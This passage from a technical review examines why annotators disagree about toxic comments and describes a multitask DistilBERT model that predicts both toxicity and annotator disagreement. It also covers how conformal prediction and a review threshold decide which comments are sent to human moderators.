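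A classifier trained on such votes may reproduce some annotators' views more closely than others'. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with participants' ratings of how racist the posts were. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues describe this part as a pilot.

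Kumar and colleagues used a much larger sample in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They recruited 17,280 Americans through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and asked each to rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of them, but the researchers had deliberately included many comments they expected to be contentious, and exact agreement is harder on a five-point scale than on a yes-or-no question.

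Holding the other traits constant, Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a participant would rate a comment at least "moderately toxic". The last column below converts the odds into a percentage, assuming the comparison group calls 30% of the comments toxic.

| Trait | Comparison group | Odds multiplied by | Share called toxic, if 30% for the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
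| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between conservatives and liberals. The lack of a political difference is compatible with what Sap and colleagues found. If conservatives are more lenient about racism and stricter about swearing, the two effects can cancel out in a random mixture of comments. People who had been targets of abuse were more likely to call a comment toxic, while people who had witnessed abuse were less likely to, possibly because they had become used to it. Participants reported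 these experiences after rating the comments, so the comments may have influenced their answers.

Even people who agree that a comment is toxic may have different reasons. Participants could give a toxic comment one or more of five labels: insult, profanity, threat, sexual harassment or identity attack. When all five participants considered a comment toxic, they chose the same set of labels only 0.4% of the time. A unanimous vote can therefore hide disagreement that would matter to a moderator whose rules treat threats and insults differently.

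In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal and colleagues examined whether people judge comments about their own group differently. Three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35 annotated the same Civil Comments. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ and the last as neither. Identity had a statistically significant effect on the annotations, but with tens of thousands of comments even a small difference can be significant. The design may also have understated the effect, because candidates had to answer at least 75% of a set of screening questions "correctly" and the recruiting company chose those with the highest scores. The researchers kept ambiguous comments about the two groups out of the screening, but choosing people who already agree on other toxic comments could still make the pools more alike.

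Differences between groups of annotators do not carry over reliably from one dataset to another. Women in Sap and colleagues' study rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier study of Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings than men on average, and Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference between women and men.

A difference between groups also does not necessarily help predict one person's answers. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), by Orlikowski and colleagues, tested whether models that predict individual annotators' answers improve when given demographic information, and found no strong evidence that they do. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In the table above, LGBTQ+ participants would call 41% of comments toxic and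 other participants 30%. For a typical comment, "not toxic" is the better guess for a member of either group, so knowing the group would not change the prediction.

Demographics may still be relevant. The models that Orlikowski and colleagues tested had already learned from each annotator's other votes, which may reveal that person's standards more directly than age or gender would. A platform that knew nothing else about its annotators might gain more from demographic information. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that attitudes, moral values and other personal traits may account for much of what the models learn. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

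Kumar and colleagues' attempt to personalise Perspective also suggests that individuals differ more than groups do. They adjusted the Perspective score above which a comment counts as toxic. Setting that threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while setting it for each person improved it by 86%. The second figure may be too high, since each participant rated only 20 comments and a threshold based on so few ratings can fit chance variation. The difference is still large enough to suggest that most disagreement is between people of the same demographic group.

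### Whether annotators agree with themselves

All these studies asked each person about each comment only once, so they cannot show how many answers would have changed on a second reading. *Consistency is Key* (2023), by Abercrombie and colleagues, argues that researchers should measure how consistently annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other. According to Xu and Jurgens, Abercrombie and colleagues reported in 2025 that annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

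That average should not be applied directly to toxicity. People should contradict themselves on a given set of comments no more often than they contradict each other, provided they answer afresh each time. By Leonardelli and colleagues' estimates, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree about ordinary tweets roughly 15% of the time, so annotators should contradict themselves on those tweets no more often than that. The rate could be much higher on tweets chosen for their difficulty.

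In 2021, Gordon and colleagues developed the disagreement deconvolution, a method that accounts for annotators' inconsistency when testing a classifier. It separates annotators' stable opinions from the noise in their answers, then compares the classifier with individual annotators instead of with their majority.

1. Estimate how often people depart from their own usual answer. Suppose that people who judge the same comments twice contradict themselves 18% of the time. This is what would happen if each answer had a 10% chance of differing from the person's usual one, because a contradiction requires one usual and one unusual answer (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18).
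2. Correct the vote share. Suppose that 34% of a large panel call a comment toxic, and let s be the share whose usual answer is "toxic". Then 0.34 = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s), which gives s = 0.30.
3. Compare the classifier's answer with each person's usual answer. If the classifier's answer is "not toxic", it agrees with 70% of the panel and disagrees with 30%. Against the majority label, the same answer would simply count as correct.
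4. Repeat this for every comment and average the results.

Muhumuza and colleagues summarise the finding that standard measures consistently overstate how well classifiers perform on subjective tasks. Annotators appear to agree more once noise is removed, but their stable opinions still differ, so a classifier that gives everyone the same answer must be wrong for some of them.

The correction in the second step works only with many votes per comment. If none of four annotators calls a comment toxic, the formula gives a share of −0.125, which is impossible. Researchers can reduce the problem by estimating noise across a whole dataset, but then they have to assume how noise varies between comments. People probably change their minds more often about sarcasm than about a plain insult, so a single noise rate would remove too much disagreement from clear comments and too little from ambiguous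 ones.

When a comment is ambiguous, the same person may read it differently on different days and give inconsistent answers, which the deconvolution counts as noise. This is reasonable for estimating how many people a classifier will satisfy, but less suitable for deciding what a moderator should see, because a comment with two plausible readings may be the kind that needs someone to look at the thread.

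Annotators also make some errors consistently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found examples in DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations. For every conversation, 123 annotators each judged whether the chatbot's response was safe. The researchers listed which of several hundred concepts appeared in each conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject by the chatbot. They then fitted a short set of rules for each annotator to predict when that person would answer "unsafe", and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' answers.

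Some annotators' rules showed that they had marked conversations as unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. They had misunderstood the task, but would probably have given the same wrong answers if asked again, so a self-consistency check would count these answers as stable opinions. Other annotators objected when a chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these differences to gaps in the policy, which left unclear whether such responses were acceptable.

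The rules also differed between groups. For instance, the rules fitted to millennials' majority answers marked some conversations as unsafe because the chatbot answered a false claim kindly and then changed the subject, which older annotators were more likely to accept. To check the method, the researchers instructed one language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. Rules fitted to real people's answers can't be checked this way, because there is no known difference to recover. Oesterling and colleagues also acknowledge that the rules describe which conversations a person considers unsafe but do not explain why. For example, someone who objects to a change of subject may have misread the policy or may disagree with it.

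### How much is perspective, ambiguity or error

The most direct way to sort disagreements by type is to have the annotators review them. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, did this for a small sample of Reddit comments. Three expert annotators had read each English comment in its thread and described what it implied, including whom it was about and whether the implication was negative. They then reviewed their answers alongside each other's and classified each disagreement as an error if someone had made a mistake, as "orthogonal" if the different answers were all correct, or as subjective if they accepted that another answer rested on a valid reading.

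The causes of disagreement varied with the question. When the question was whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative, errors alone accounted for disagreement on 21% of the comments, and subjective differences alone for 4%. When it was what kind of claim the comment made, such as one about a group's behaviour or its nature, errors accounted for 11%, subjective differences for 15% and orthogonal answers for 23%. Even experts who could see the context made far more mistakes than the 0.5% that Sandri and colleagues' linguist attributed to crowd workers. One reason is that people can recognise their own mistakes when an outsider cannot, although seeing the others' answers may also have persuaded some of them to concede.

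These percentages come from only 47 comments, which Schouten and colleagues chose from those on which the annotators already agreed about toxicity, so they do not apply to toxicity votes in general. Across all the English comments, agreement on toxicity was only fair (Fleiss' kappa of 0.35), even though the annotators could read the surrounding conversation.

Another way to estimate how much disagreement comes from perspective is to measure how often annotators contradict themselves. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about 29% of the time on Leonardelli and colleagues' deliberately difficult tweets. If the same annotators had contradicted themselves 25% of the time, stable differences between people would account for only 4 of the 29 points, or about a seventh of the disagreement. Sandri and colleagues attributed two thirds of disagreement to subjectivity. For stable differences to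 account for that share here, annotators would have to contradict themselves only about 10% of the time. Neither study measured self-contradiction, so anything from a seventh to two thirds remains plausible for these tweets. Some of the stable differences could also come from people who misunderstood the instructions in the same way each time.

Careless error is unlikely to explain most disagreement in well-screened datasets, because the disagreement varies with the content of the comments and the beliefs of the annotators, and random mistakes would not. Annotators clearly differ in perspective, most of all on comments about race. It is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from ambiguous comments, since a person's answers can be inconsistent either because a comment has two readings or because of a momentary lapse.

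None of these toxicity datasets combines repeated judgements, full context and explanations, which together would make it possible to separate the causes of disagreement. Nearly all the annotators were crowd workers giving their own opinions or applying brief instructions, so the results cannot show how often working moderators would disagree when applying a rulebook they use every day.

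## How a model is trained to predict toxicity and disagreement together

A developer who has the annotators' individual votes can use them in training without knowing why the annotators disagreed. Villate-Castillo and colleagues do this with a multitask model, a single network with one output that predicts the majority label and another that predicts how evenly the annotators split. Predicting the split is an auxiliary task, a second prediction that shares most of the network's parameters with the main one.

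### The soft-label auxiliary task

The design builds on *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues, 2021), which used soft labels as the auxiliary task. The paper tested the idea on two language problems unrelated to toxicity. The first was tagging each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, using votes from 177 annotators, with at least five votes per item. The second was judging whether a proposed stem belongs to a word, as "run" does to "running", using votes from 26 annotators, with at least four per item.

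For each problem they trained a single-task network to predict the correct label, and a multitask network that also predicted the soft label. The multitask network's loss was a plain sum:

total loss = loss on the label + loss on the soft label

The researchers saw no need to weight the two parts, because both targets are probability distributions that add up to 1, which puts their errors on the same scale.

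They tried three losses for the soft label. The first was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the annotators'. The second was the inverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions in the formula. They expected it to work best because it favours narrow predictions centred on answers that annotators might agree on. The third was cross-entropy, which differs from the ordinary KL divergence only by an amount that training cannot change.

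The reference labels in both datasets came from a separate source and did not always match the annotators' majority. The multitask network therefore had information that the single-task network lacked. To make the comparison fairer, Fornaciari and colleagues repeated the experiment with majority labels as the main training target, still testing on the reference labels. These are the averages over ten runs with the inverse KL divergence:

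| Problem | Labels used in training | Accuracy, single-task | Accuracy, multitask | F1, single-task | F1, multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, cross-validation | Reference | 85.7% | 86.6% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| Parts of speech, separate test set | Reference | 85.8% | 86.3% | 0.746 | 0.750 |
| Stems | Reference | 73.6% | 77.1% | 0.576 | 0.584 |
| Parts of speech, cross-validation | Majority | 75.2% | 76.0% | 0.670 | 0.678 |
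| Parts of speech, separate test set | Majority | 77.8% | 79.2% | 0.606 | 0.619 |
| Stems | Majority | 71.3% | 77.5% | 0.589 | 0.579 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but F1 did not. On the stem problem, the other two losses lowered F1 regardless of which labels the network learned from. Accuracy improved significantly in most of the tests and F1 did not, although Fornaciari and colleagues write that their method always brings a significant improvement.

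Their results also give a rough idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. Training with ordinary KL divergence or cross-entropy should produce practically the same network, yet their average accuracies differ by up to 0.3 points on parts of speech and 1.2 points on stems. Most of the gains in the table are larger than these differences, but the 0.45-point gain on the separate test set with reference labels is similar in size.

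Fornaciari and colleagues conjecture that the second task acts as a regulariser, which is anything in training that makes a network less likely to memorise its examples. A network with millions of parameters can memorise the majority label of a comment on which annotators split 6 to 4, even though a different panel might have voted the other way. If the same parameters must also predict how the votes split, memorising the label helps less.

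They compare this with label smoothing, a common regulariser that replaces a target of 1 with something like 0.95 for every example. Smoothing lowers the target equally for a unanimous vote and a 6 to 4 vote, while a soft label lowers it only where annotators disagreed. But in the multitask network, the main output still has a target of exactly 0 or 1, so the soft label can influence that output only through the shared parameters.

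There is little evidence that the second task helps mainly by preventing overconfidence about ambiguous items. If it did, its benefits should be concentrated on those items, but annotators agreed slightly more on the items that only the multitask network got right than on those that only the single-task network got right. Training on majority labels does not settle the question either, because the soft labels add the size of the majority, which majority labels leave out. The network may have improved because it had this extra information, not because the second task regularised it. Giving the second task randomly shuffled soft labels would help to separate the two explanations, since any remaining benefit could not come from the votes.

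### One encoder and two outputs

Villate-Castillo and colleagues apply the same idea to toxicity, but replace the soft label with a single disagreement score. Their network starts with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT already trained on a large amount of general text. DistilBERT is the encoder, which turns a comment into 768 numbers for the outputs to use. It accepts up to 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The version they chose converts all text to lower case, so a comment written in capitals becomes identical to the same words written normally.

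The toxicity output turns the 768 numbers into a probability, and a comment counts as toxic if the probability is at least 0.5. The disagreement output uses the same 768 numbers to predict a disagreement score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the encoder in response to errors in either prediction, which affects both predictions. For example, the encoder has to detect signs of sarcasm to predict disagreement, and the toxicity output can then use those signs too.

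For comparison, Villate-Castillo and colleagues also trained a single-task model for each prediction, with the same losses and settings. Running both models requires two encoders, which roughly doubles the memory and computation needed for each comment.

Xu and Jurgens sort models of disagreement by what they predict and how they pool annotators. This model pools all annotators instead of having a separate output for each one, and it predicts one number about the group, so it needs no information about who the annotators are.

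### The disagreement score

If a is the vote share, the disagreement score is:

d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also considered entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability:

entropy = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

| Vote share | Disagreement score d | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
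| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

They preferred d because entropy hardly distinguishes between near-even votes, and because halving d gives the share of annotators in the minority. Mistaken votes also affect d less. One mistake in ten votes on an otherwise unanimous comment raises d to 0.2 but entropy to 0.47.

The majority label and d together determine the vote share a exactly, so the auxiliary target restores only the information that the majority vote removed. If the majority label is "not toxic", a = d/2, and if it is "toxic", a = 1 − d/2. For example, a score of d = 0.6 means a vote share of 0.3 for a comment labelled "not toxic" and 0.7 for one labelled "toxic".

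A single-task model trained on soft labels would have the same information as the multitask model. Villate-Castillo and colleagues instead trained their single-task classifier on majority labels, so any advantage for the multitask model could come from the extra information, the second task, or both.

Predicting d separately can still be better than calculating it from a predicted vote share. Suppose a comment contains a slang word that is either a vicious insult or a compliment, and the model cannot determine which. The vote share is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.05, so the best single prediction is 0.5, which the formula turns into a disagreement score of 1. But d is 0.1 in both cases. If the model has learned that comments of this kind rarely divide people, a separate output can predict a low score while the toxicity output stays at 0.5. The two outputs can then distinguish a comment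 that people disagree about from one that the model cannot classify confidently. However, the design does not force the outputs to be consistent, so the network could give a comment a toxicity probability of 0.99 and a disagreement score of 0.95.

Small panels understate this score, as they do other measures of disagreement. If a comment divides the whole population evenly, panels of ten give it an average score of 0.75. A model that predicts the average score perfectly would therefore give the comment 0.75 rather than 1, which matters when choosing a threshold.

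### The two losses

The toxicity output uses a weighted form of focal loss, which concentrates training on comments that the model finds difficult:

focal loss = −w × (1 − p)^k × ln p

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and k controls how much the formula discounts easy comments. The weight w depends on the comment's class and makes up for the smaller number of toxic comments. With k = 0 and w = 1, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. Raising k to 2 multiplies the cross-entropy by 0.01 when p is 0.9 and by 0.16 when p is 0.6.

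Villate-Castillo and colleagues chose focal loss partly because earlier work had found that it improves calibration on unbalanced data by making predictions less extreme. If 90% of comments of a certain kind have a toxic majority, cross-entropy is lowest at a prediction of 0.90, but focal loss with k = 2 and equal class weights is lowest at about 0.69. This difference would worsen the calibration of a model that had learned the true rate, but it can help in practice because networks trained with cross-entropy are often overconfident about new comments. Class weights also shift the probabilities. With cross-entropy, weights that balanced a collection in which 38.5% of comments are toxic would raise a prediction of 0.50 to 0.61. Developers should therefore check the toxicity output against real votes before reading it as a probability.

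For the disagreement output, Villate-Castillo and colleagues tried three losses. Cross-entropy works as it does for a soft label, with d as the target. Squared error is (d − d̂)², where d̂ is the predicted score. Both losses are lowest, on average, when the model predicts the mean score of similar comments, but they correct mistakes at different speeds. If the true score is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.05, cross-entropy pushes the prediction up about ten times as hard as squared error does.

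The remaining option divides the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins and predicts a probability for each. It comes from *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification* (2024), by Guha and colleagues. Ordinary classification would treat every wrong bin as equally wrong, so their loss takes distance into account:

loss = Σ (|d − c|^0.5 × q) − 0.1 × H

The sum runs over the bins, c is the centre of a bin, q is the probability the model gives it, and H is the entropy of all 20 probabilities. If the true score is 0.6, putting all the probability in the bin centred on 0.625 gives a loss of 0.16, and putting it all in the one centred on 0.975 gives 0.61. The entropy term lowers the loss when the model spreads its probability across bins. Bins can also represent two separate possibilities. If a remark may or may not be sarcastic, the model can put probability near both 0 and 0.8 instead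 of predicting 0.4, which would be wrong either way.

Some disagreement scores are also much rarer than others. Villate-Castillo and colleagues therefore include weights in all three losses, setting them separately for each 0.1-wide range of scores.

To train both outputs at once, the developer has to combine the two losses:

total loss = toxicity loss + λ × disagreement loss

A large λ trains the encoder mainly to predict disagreement, and a small one gives the auxiliary task almost no effect. Villate-Castillo and colleagues do not state in their paper how they weighted the losses, so anyone rebuilding the model would have to look for λ in their published scripts and logs. An unweighted sum (λ = 1) would follow Fornaciari and colleagues, but their reason for leaving out weights does not apply here, because focal loss shrinks the toxicity loss on easy comments and squared error can give the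 encoder much smaller gradients than cross-entropy does. If λ stays the same while the disagreement loss changes, the balance between the two tasks changes too, so differences in results between the three disagreement losses may partly reflect that change in balance.

The other settings are conventional for a model of this kind. Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained the model in batches of 32 comments with the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01. They raised the learning rate gradually during the first pass through the data, and stopped training when the loss did not improve for two passes.

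### Conformal prediction for labels

The trained network gives each comment a toxicity probability and a disagreement score, but does not indicate how reliable either is. Conformal prediction estimates their reliability from the model's errors on comments it did not train on. It returns a set of plausible answers for a label and an interval for a number.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues found no earlier study that applied conformal prediction to toxic language, apart from an introductory example in Angelopoulos and Bates's *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). More recently, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues used it in *Are you sure?* to look for bias in moderation models, by measuring how uncertain the models are about messages annotated by people from vulnerable groups.

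The simplest method for labels is the least ambiguous set-valued classifier (LAC). Suppose a developer wants the predicted set to contain the correct label 90% of the time and has reserved 19 labelled comments as a calibration set.

1. Give each calibration comment a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its correct label. If a comment is toxic and the model gave "toxic" a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3. High scores mean bad predictions.
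2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where n is the number of calibration comments. With 19 comments, that is the 18th. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. For a new comment, keep every label whose own score would be 0.62 or lower, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.38.

If the model gives a new comment a 0.80 probability of being toxic, "not toxic" has a probability of 0.20 and is excluded, so the set contains only "toxic". If the model gives it 0.55, the set contains both labels. With two labels, the method keeps both whenever the probability of toxicity falls within a band around 0.5, here from 0.38 to 0.62. The calibration set determines how wide the band is.

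The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new comment comes from the same source as the 19 calibration comments, so that all 20 could equally well have arrived in any order, the new comment's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 lowest, in which case the set contains the correct label. This is true even for a poor model, which produces higher scores and therefore more sets with both labels.

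The 90% guarantee holds on average over all comments, not for each one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right about one group, which makes up 90% of the population, and always wrong about the other 10%. This method still has 90% coverage. About 92% of Civil Comments have a "not toxic" majority, so a system that gave every comment the set "not toxic" would meet a 90% guarantee while missing every toxic comment.

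The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, a set of 1,000 comments typically gives actual coverage between 88% and 92%, which they consider enough for most purposes. Villate-Castillo and colleagues refer to a single "validation/calibration dataset", so they may have used the same comments to calibrate the model and to decide when to stop training. That would weaken the guarantee slightly, because the model would no longer be independent of those comments.

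A very accurate classifier creates a different problem. If it gets more than 90% of the calibration comments right, the score in step 2 is below 0.5, so a label needs a probability above 0.5 to stay in the set. No comment can then keep both labels, and the most doubtful comments keep neither. Villate-Castillo and colleagues used a selection in which 38.5% of comments were toxic, which is hard enough to classify that some comments keep both labels. On ordinary news comments, where about 8% are toxic, a classifier could easily be more than 90% accurate. A platform would then need to set a stricter target, such as 98% coverage, or treat an empty set as a sign of doubt.

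Villate-Castillo and colleagues also tested two other methods for labels. Class-conditional LAC carries out steps 1 and 2 separately for toxic and non-toxic calibration comments. It keeps a label for a new comment if the label's score is no higher than the cut-off for that class. This guarantees 90% coverage for both toxic and non-toxic comments, so the system cannot ignore the rarer class.

Conformal risk control lets the developer choose which error to limit, as long as that error becomes rarer as the sets grow. Villate-Castillo and colleagues chose to limit the share of correct labels missing from the sets. Each comment has only one correct label, so this is the same error that LAC limits, and the two methods should give almost identical sets.

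### Conformal prediction for disagreement

The basic method uses the size of the error in the predicted disagreement score as the conformal score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the general procedure, which has three steps when applied here.

1. For each calibration comment, calculate |d − d̂|, the distance between the actual and the predicted disagreement score.
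2. Sort these distances and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. In Villate-Castillo and colleagues' experiments, it was about 0.32.
3. For a new comment, the interval runs from d̂ − 0.32 to d̂ + 0.32, cut off at 0 and 1.

By the same argument about ranks, at least 90% of such intervals contain the comment's actual score, on average. Before the cut-off, every interval is 0.64 wide, whether the comment is a plain insult or an obscure joke. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call this far from ideal when some cases are much noisier than others.

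The interval covers nearly two thirds of the scale, partly because of chance in the votes. When a comment divides the population evenly, ten annotators' votes produce a score from 0.6 to 1 about 89% of the time. Even a model given the true vote share would need an interval about 0.4 wide to cover the score of one panel for such a comment.

The other interval methods try to adapt the interval's width to each comment. The gamma score divides each error by the predicted score, so the interval grows in proportion to the prediction. The residual normalised score divides each error by its expected size, which a second model estimates from similar comments. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that such error models are often poor in practice.

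The method by Guha and colleagues applies only to the version with 20 bins. It keeps the bins whose predicted probability is above a cut-off calculated from the calibration set. In its original form, the method can return two separate ranges. Villate-Castillo and colleagues instead use a single interval from the lowest kept bin to the highest. If the model predicts that a comment is probably either clear or hotly disputed, the interval is therefore wide and includes the unlikely values in between.

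### What the guarantee covers

The guarantees apply to the recorded votes, not to what a larger public would think. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the set "toxic" counts as correct, although four annotators would reject it. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on photographs of skin conditions, where doctors often disagree. They calibrated on the doctors' combined votes for 72% coverage, but coverage of the individual doctors' opinions fell short of that by an average of 10%. To correct this, they draw several labels for each calibration example in proportion to the votes. A 6 to 4 comment would then enter the calibration set as toxic about 60% of the time and as harmless about 40%.

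The intervals for disagreement have a similar limitation. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) points out that when annotators' votes are used in place of the true distribution of opinion, the guarantee holds only for the votes. The intervals will often cover the true distribution too, because noisy calibration data tends to make them wider, but proving this requires further assumptions.

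Both guarantees also assume that future comments resemble the calibration comments. A platform that calibrated on heavily annotated comments from 2015 to 2017 could not rely on 90% coverage for its comments today. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a correction that gives more weight to the calibration comments most like the new ones. It works if the mix of comments is all that has changed and the developer knows how it changed. If people now judge the same words differently, the platform needs new votes from annotators.

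### The review rule

Villate-Castillo and colleagues send a comment to a moderator if either of two things is true:

- both labels remain in its set
- the upper end of its disagreement interval exceeds γ, the ambiguity threshold that the moderator chooses

Otherwise, the classifier's answer stands. The description of the experiments specifies that the second condition applies to the interval's upper end. Another passage describes the condition as the interval being "larger than" γ, which could refer to its width. That reading cannot be right for the basic method, because all its intervals have the same width and the rule would send every comment or none.

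Suppose a sarcastic comment has a toxicity probability of 0.80 and a predicted disagreement score of 0.5. With the cut-off of 0.62 from the example above, its set contains only "toxic", so the first condition does not apply. Its disagreement interval runs from 0.18 to 0.82. If the threshold γ is 0.7, the upper end exceeds it and the comment goes to a moderator. If γ is 0.9, the software treats the comment as toxic without review. If most annotators voted "toxic", the interval corresponds to a toxic vote share between 0.59 and 0.91, so the split might be anywhere between about 6 to 4 and about 9 to 1.

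These invented comments show how the two conditions work together when γ is 0.7:

| Comment | Toxicity probability | Labels kept | Predicted disagreement | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | 0.96 | Toxic | 0.15 | 0 to 0.47 | Treated as toxic |
| Sarcasm | 0.80 | Toxic | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.82 | Review, because people may disagree |
| Unfamiliar slang | 0.50 | Both | 0.20 | 0 to 0.52 | Review, because the model is unsure |
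| Polite question | 0.04 | Not toxic | 0.05 | 0 to 0.37 | Published |

The basic interval method adds 0.32 to every prediction, which only moves the threshold. With γ at 0.7, the rule sends every comment with a predicted score above 0.38, which corresponds to about one annotator in five dissenting. A moderator who chose that setting to see only votes closer than about 2 to 1 would therefore receive many comments with clearer predicted majorities. Lowering γ below 0.32 has no effect, because the rule already sends every comment. The gamma score also leaves the order of the comments unchanged, because the interval's upper end always rises with the prediction. Only methods whose intervals depend on more than the predicted score can change which comments reach a moderator first.

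The interval limits how many disputed comments the rule can miss. The second condition misses a comment with an actual score above γ only if that score is also above the comment's interval, which happens for at most 10% of all comments on average. Because this limit is a share of all comments rather than of the disputed ones, the rule could miss every disputed comment and still meet the guarantee if only one comment in ten had a score above γ.

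The rule does not limit the review load. Moderators can reduce the load by raising γ, but that affects only the comments sent because of predicted disagreement. The number sent because both labels remain depends on the classifier and the coverage the developer chose.

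## What the experiments on this design found

Villate-Castillo and colleagues published their experiments in *Neurocomputing* in September 2025. They used their selection of Civil Comments with at least ten annotators each; 38.5% of these comments were labeled toxic by a majority of their annotators. They trained on 315,685 comments and tested on 38,855, which left about 33,600 for validation and calibration.

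The researchers tested one version of the multitask model for each disagreement loss (cross-entropy, squared error and 20 bins) against the matching single-task models. In the review experiments, they ran a separate classifier and disagreement model side by side so that they could apply the same rule to this pair as to the multitask model.

### Accuracy

| Model | F1 | ECE | Adaptive calibration error | Log loss |
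|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task classifier | 71.61 | 0.096 | 0.0001039 | 0.6407 |
| Multitask, cross-entropy | 72.15 | 0.12 | 0.0001013 | 0.6326 |
| Multitask, squared error | 72.48 | 0.12 | 0.0001002 | 0.6372 |
| Multitask, 20 bins | 71.89 | 0.073 | 0.0001058 | 0.6570 |

F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, rises by between 0.28 and 0.87 points in all three versions. If the model misses toxic comments about as often as it flags harmless ones, the largest gain means it finds 72.5 of every 100 toxic comments instead of 71.6, with a similar fall in false alarms. Villate-Castillo and colleagues call the improvement clear for the first two versions, but write that the gains in classification are not substantial.

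Predictions of the disagreement score improve too.

| Loss | Squared error, single-task | Squared error, multitask | Absolute error, single-task | Absolute error, multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0461 | 0.0444 | 0.169 | 0.166 |
| Squared error | 0.0460 | 0.0458 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 20 bins | 0.0673 | 0.0521 | 0.208 | 0.183 |

The 20-bin version improves the most, but it started far behind and still predicts disagreement less accurately than the others. An average error of 0.166 in the score corresponds to an error of about eight percentage points in the predicted share of annotators in the minority.

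Some of that error is unavoidable. When a comment divides the population evenly, ten votes vary so much that even a perfect predictor would have a squared error of about 0.04, or about 0.06 at a true vote share of 0.3. This minimum error is lower for clear comments and for those with more votes, but models with an error of 0.044 to 0.046 may have little room to improve.

The predictions of disagreement are still only moderately informative. The widths of the gamma intervals, which grow with the predicted score, correlate with actual disagreement at about 0.50. This suggests that the predictions account for roughly a quarter of the variation in disagreement scores. Adding the toxicity task raises the correlation only from 0.496 to 0.504 with the cross-entropy loss.

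### One run per model

Villate-Castillo and colleagues report one result per model, with no measure of spread. They fixed the random seeds, which determine things like the starting values of new parameters and the order of the training comments. A fixed seed lets other researchers reproduce a run, but it does not show how much the result would change with a different seed.

With 38,855 test comments, the choice of comments gives an F1 of about 72 a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. The error in the difference between two models is smaller than this would suggest, because both were tested on the same comments. If the choice of comments were the only source of chance variation, the 0.87-point gain would probably be real.

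Training also adds variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks and found a variance in accuracy of 18.22 on one of them, which is a standard deviation of more than four percentage points. A model trained on 315,685 comments should vary much less. In a different setting, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. If the same ratio held here, two runs of the same toxicity model would typically differ by nearly 0.7 points, which is larger than two of the three reported gains. The ratio may well be different for this model, and only repeated runs could establish it.

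All three multitask versions beat the single-task classifier, but they are all compared with the same run of that classifier, so one unlucky run would make all three look better. The later results on uncertainty and review come from the same trained networks, so they do not independently confirm the improvement. Ten runs of each model would be just enough to detect a gain of half a point if the standard deviation between runs were 0.6.

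Bisharat and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they learned from majority labels or soft labels, using ten splits of the data and five seeds. The gain was small, but the soft-label model matched the annotators' votes better with every seed. The experiment tested soft labels for cyberbullying severity, not an auxiliary task, so it makes a small benefit from the votes more plausible but doesn't confirm the toxicity results.

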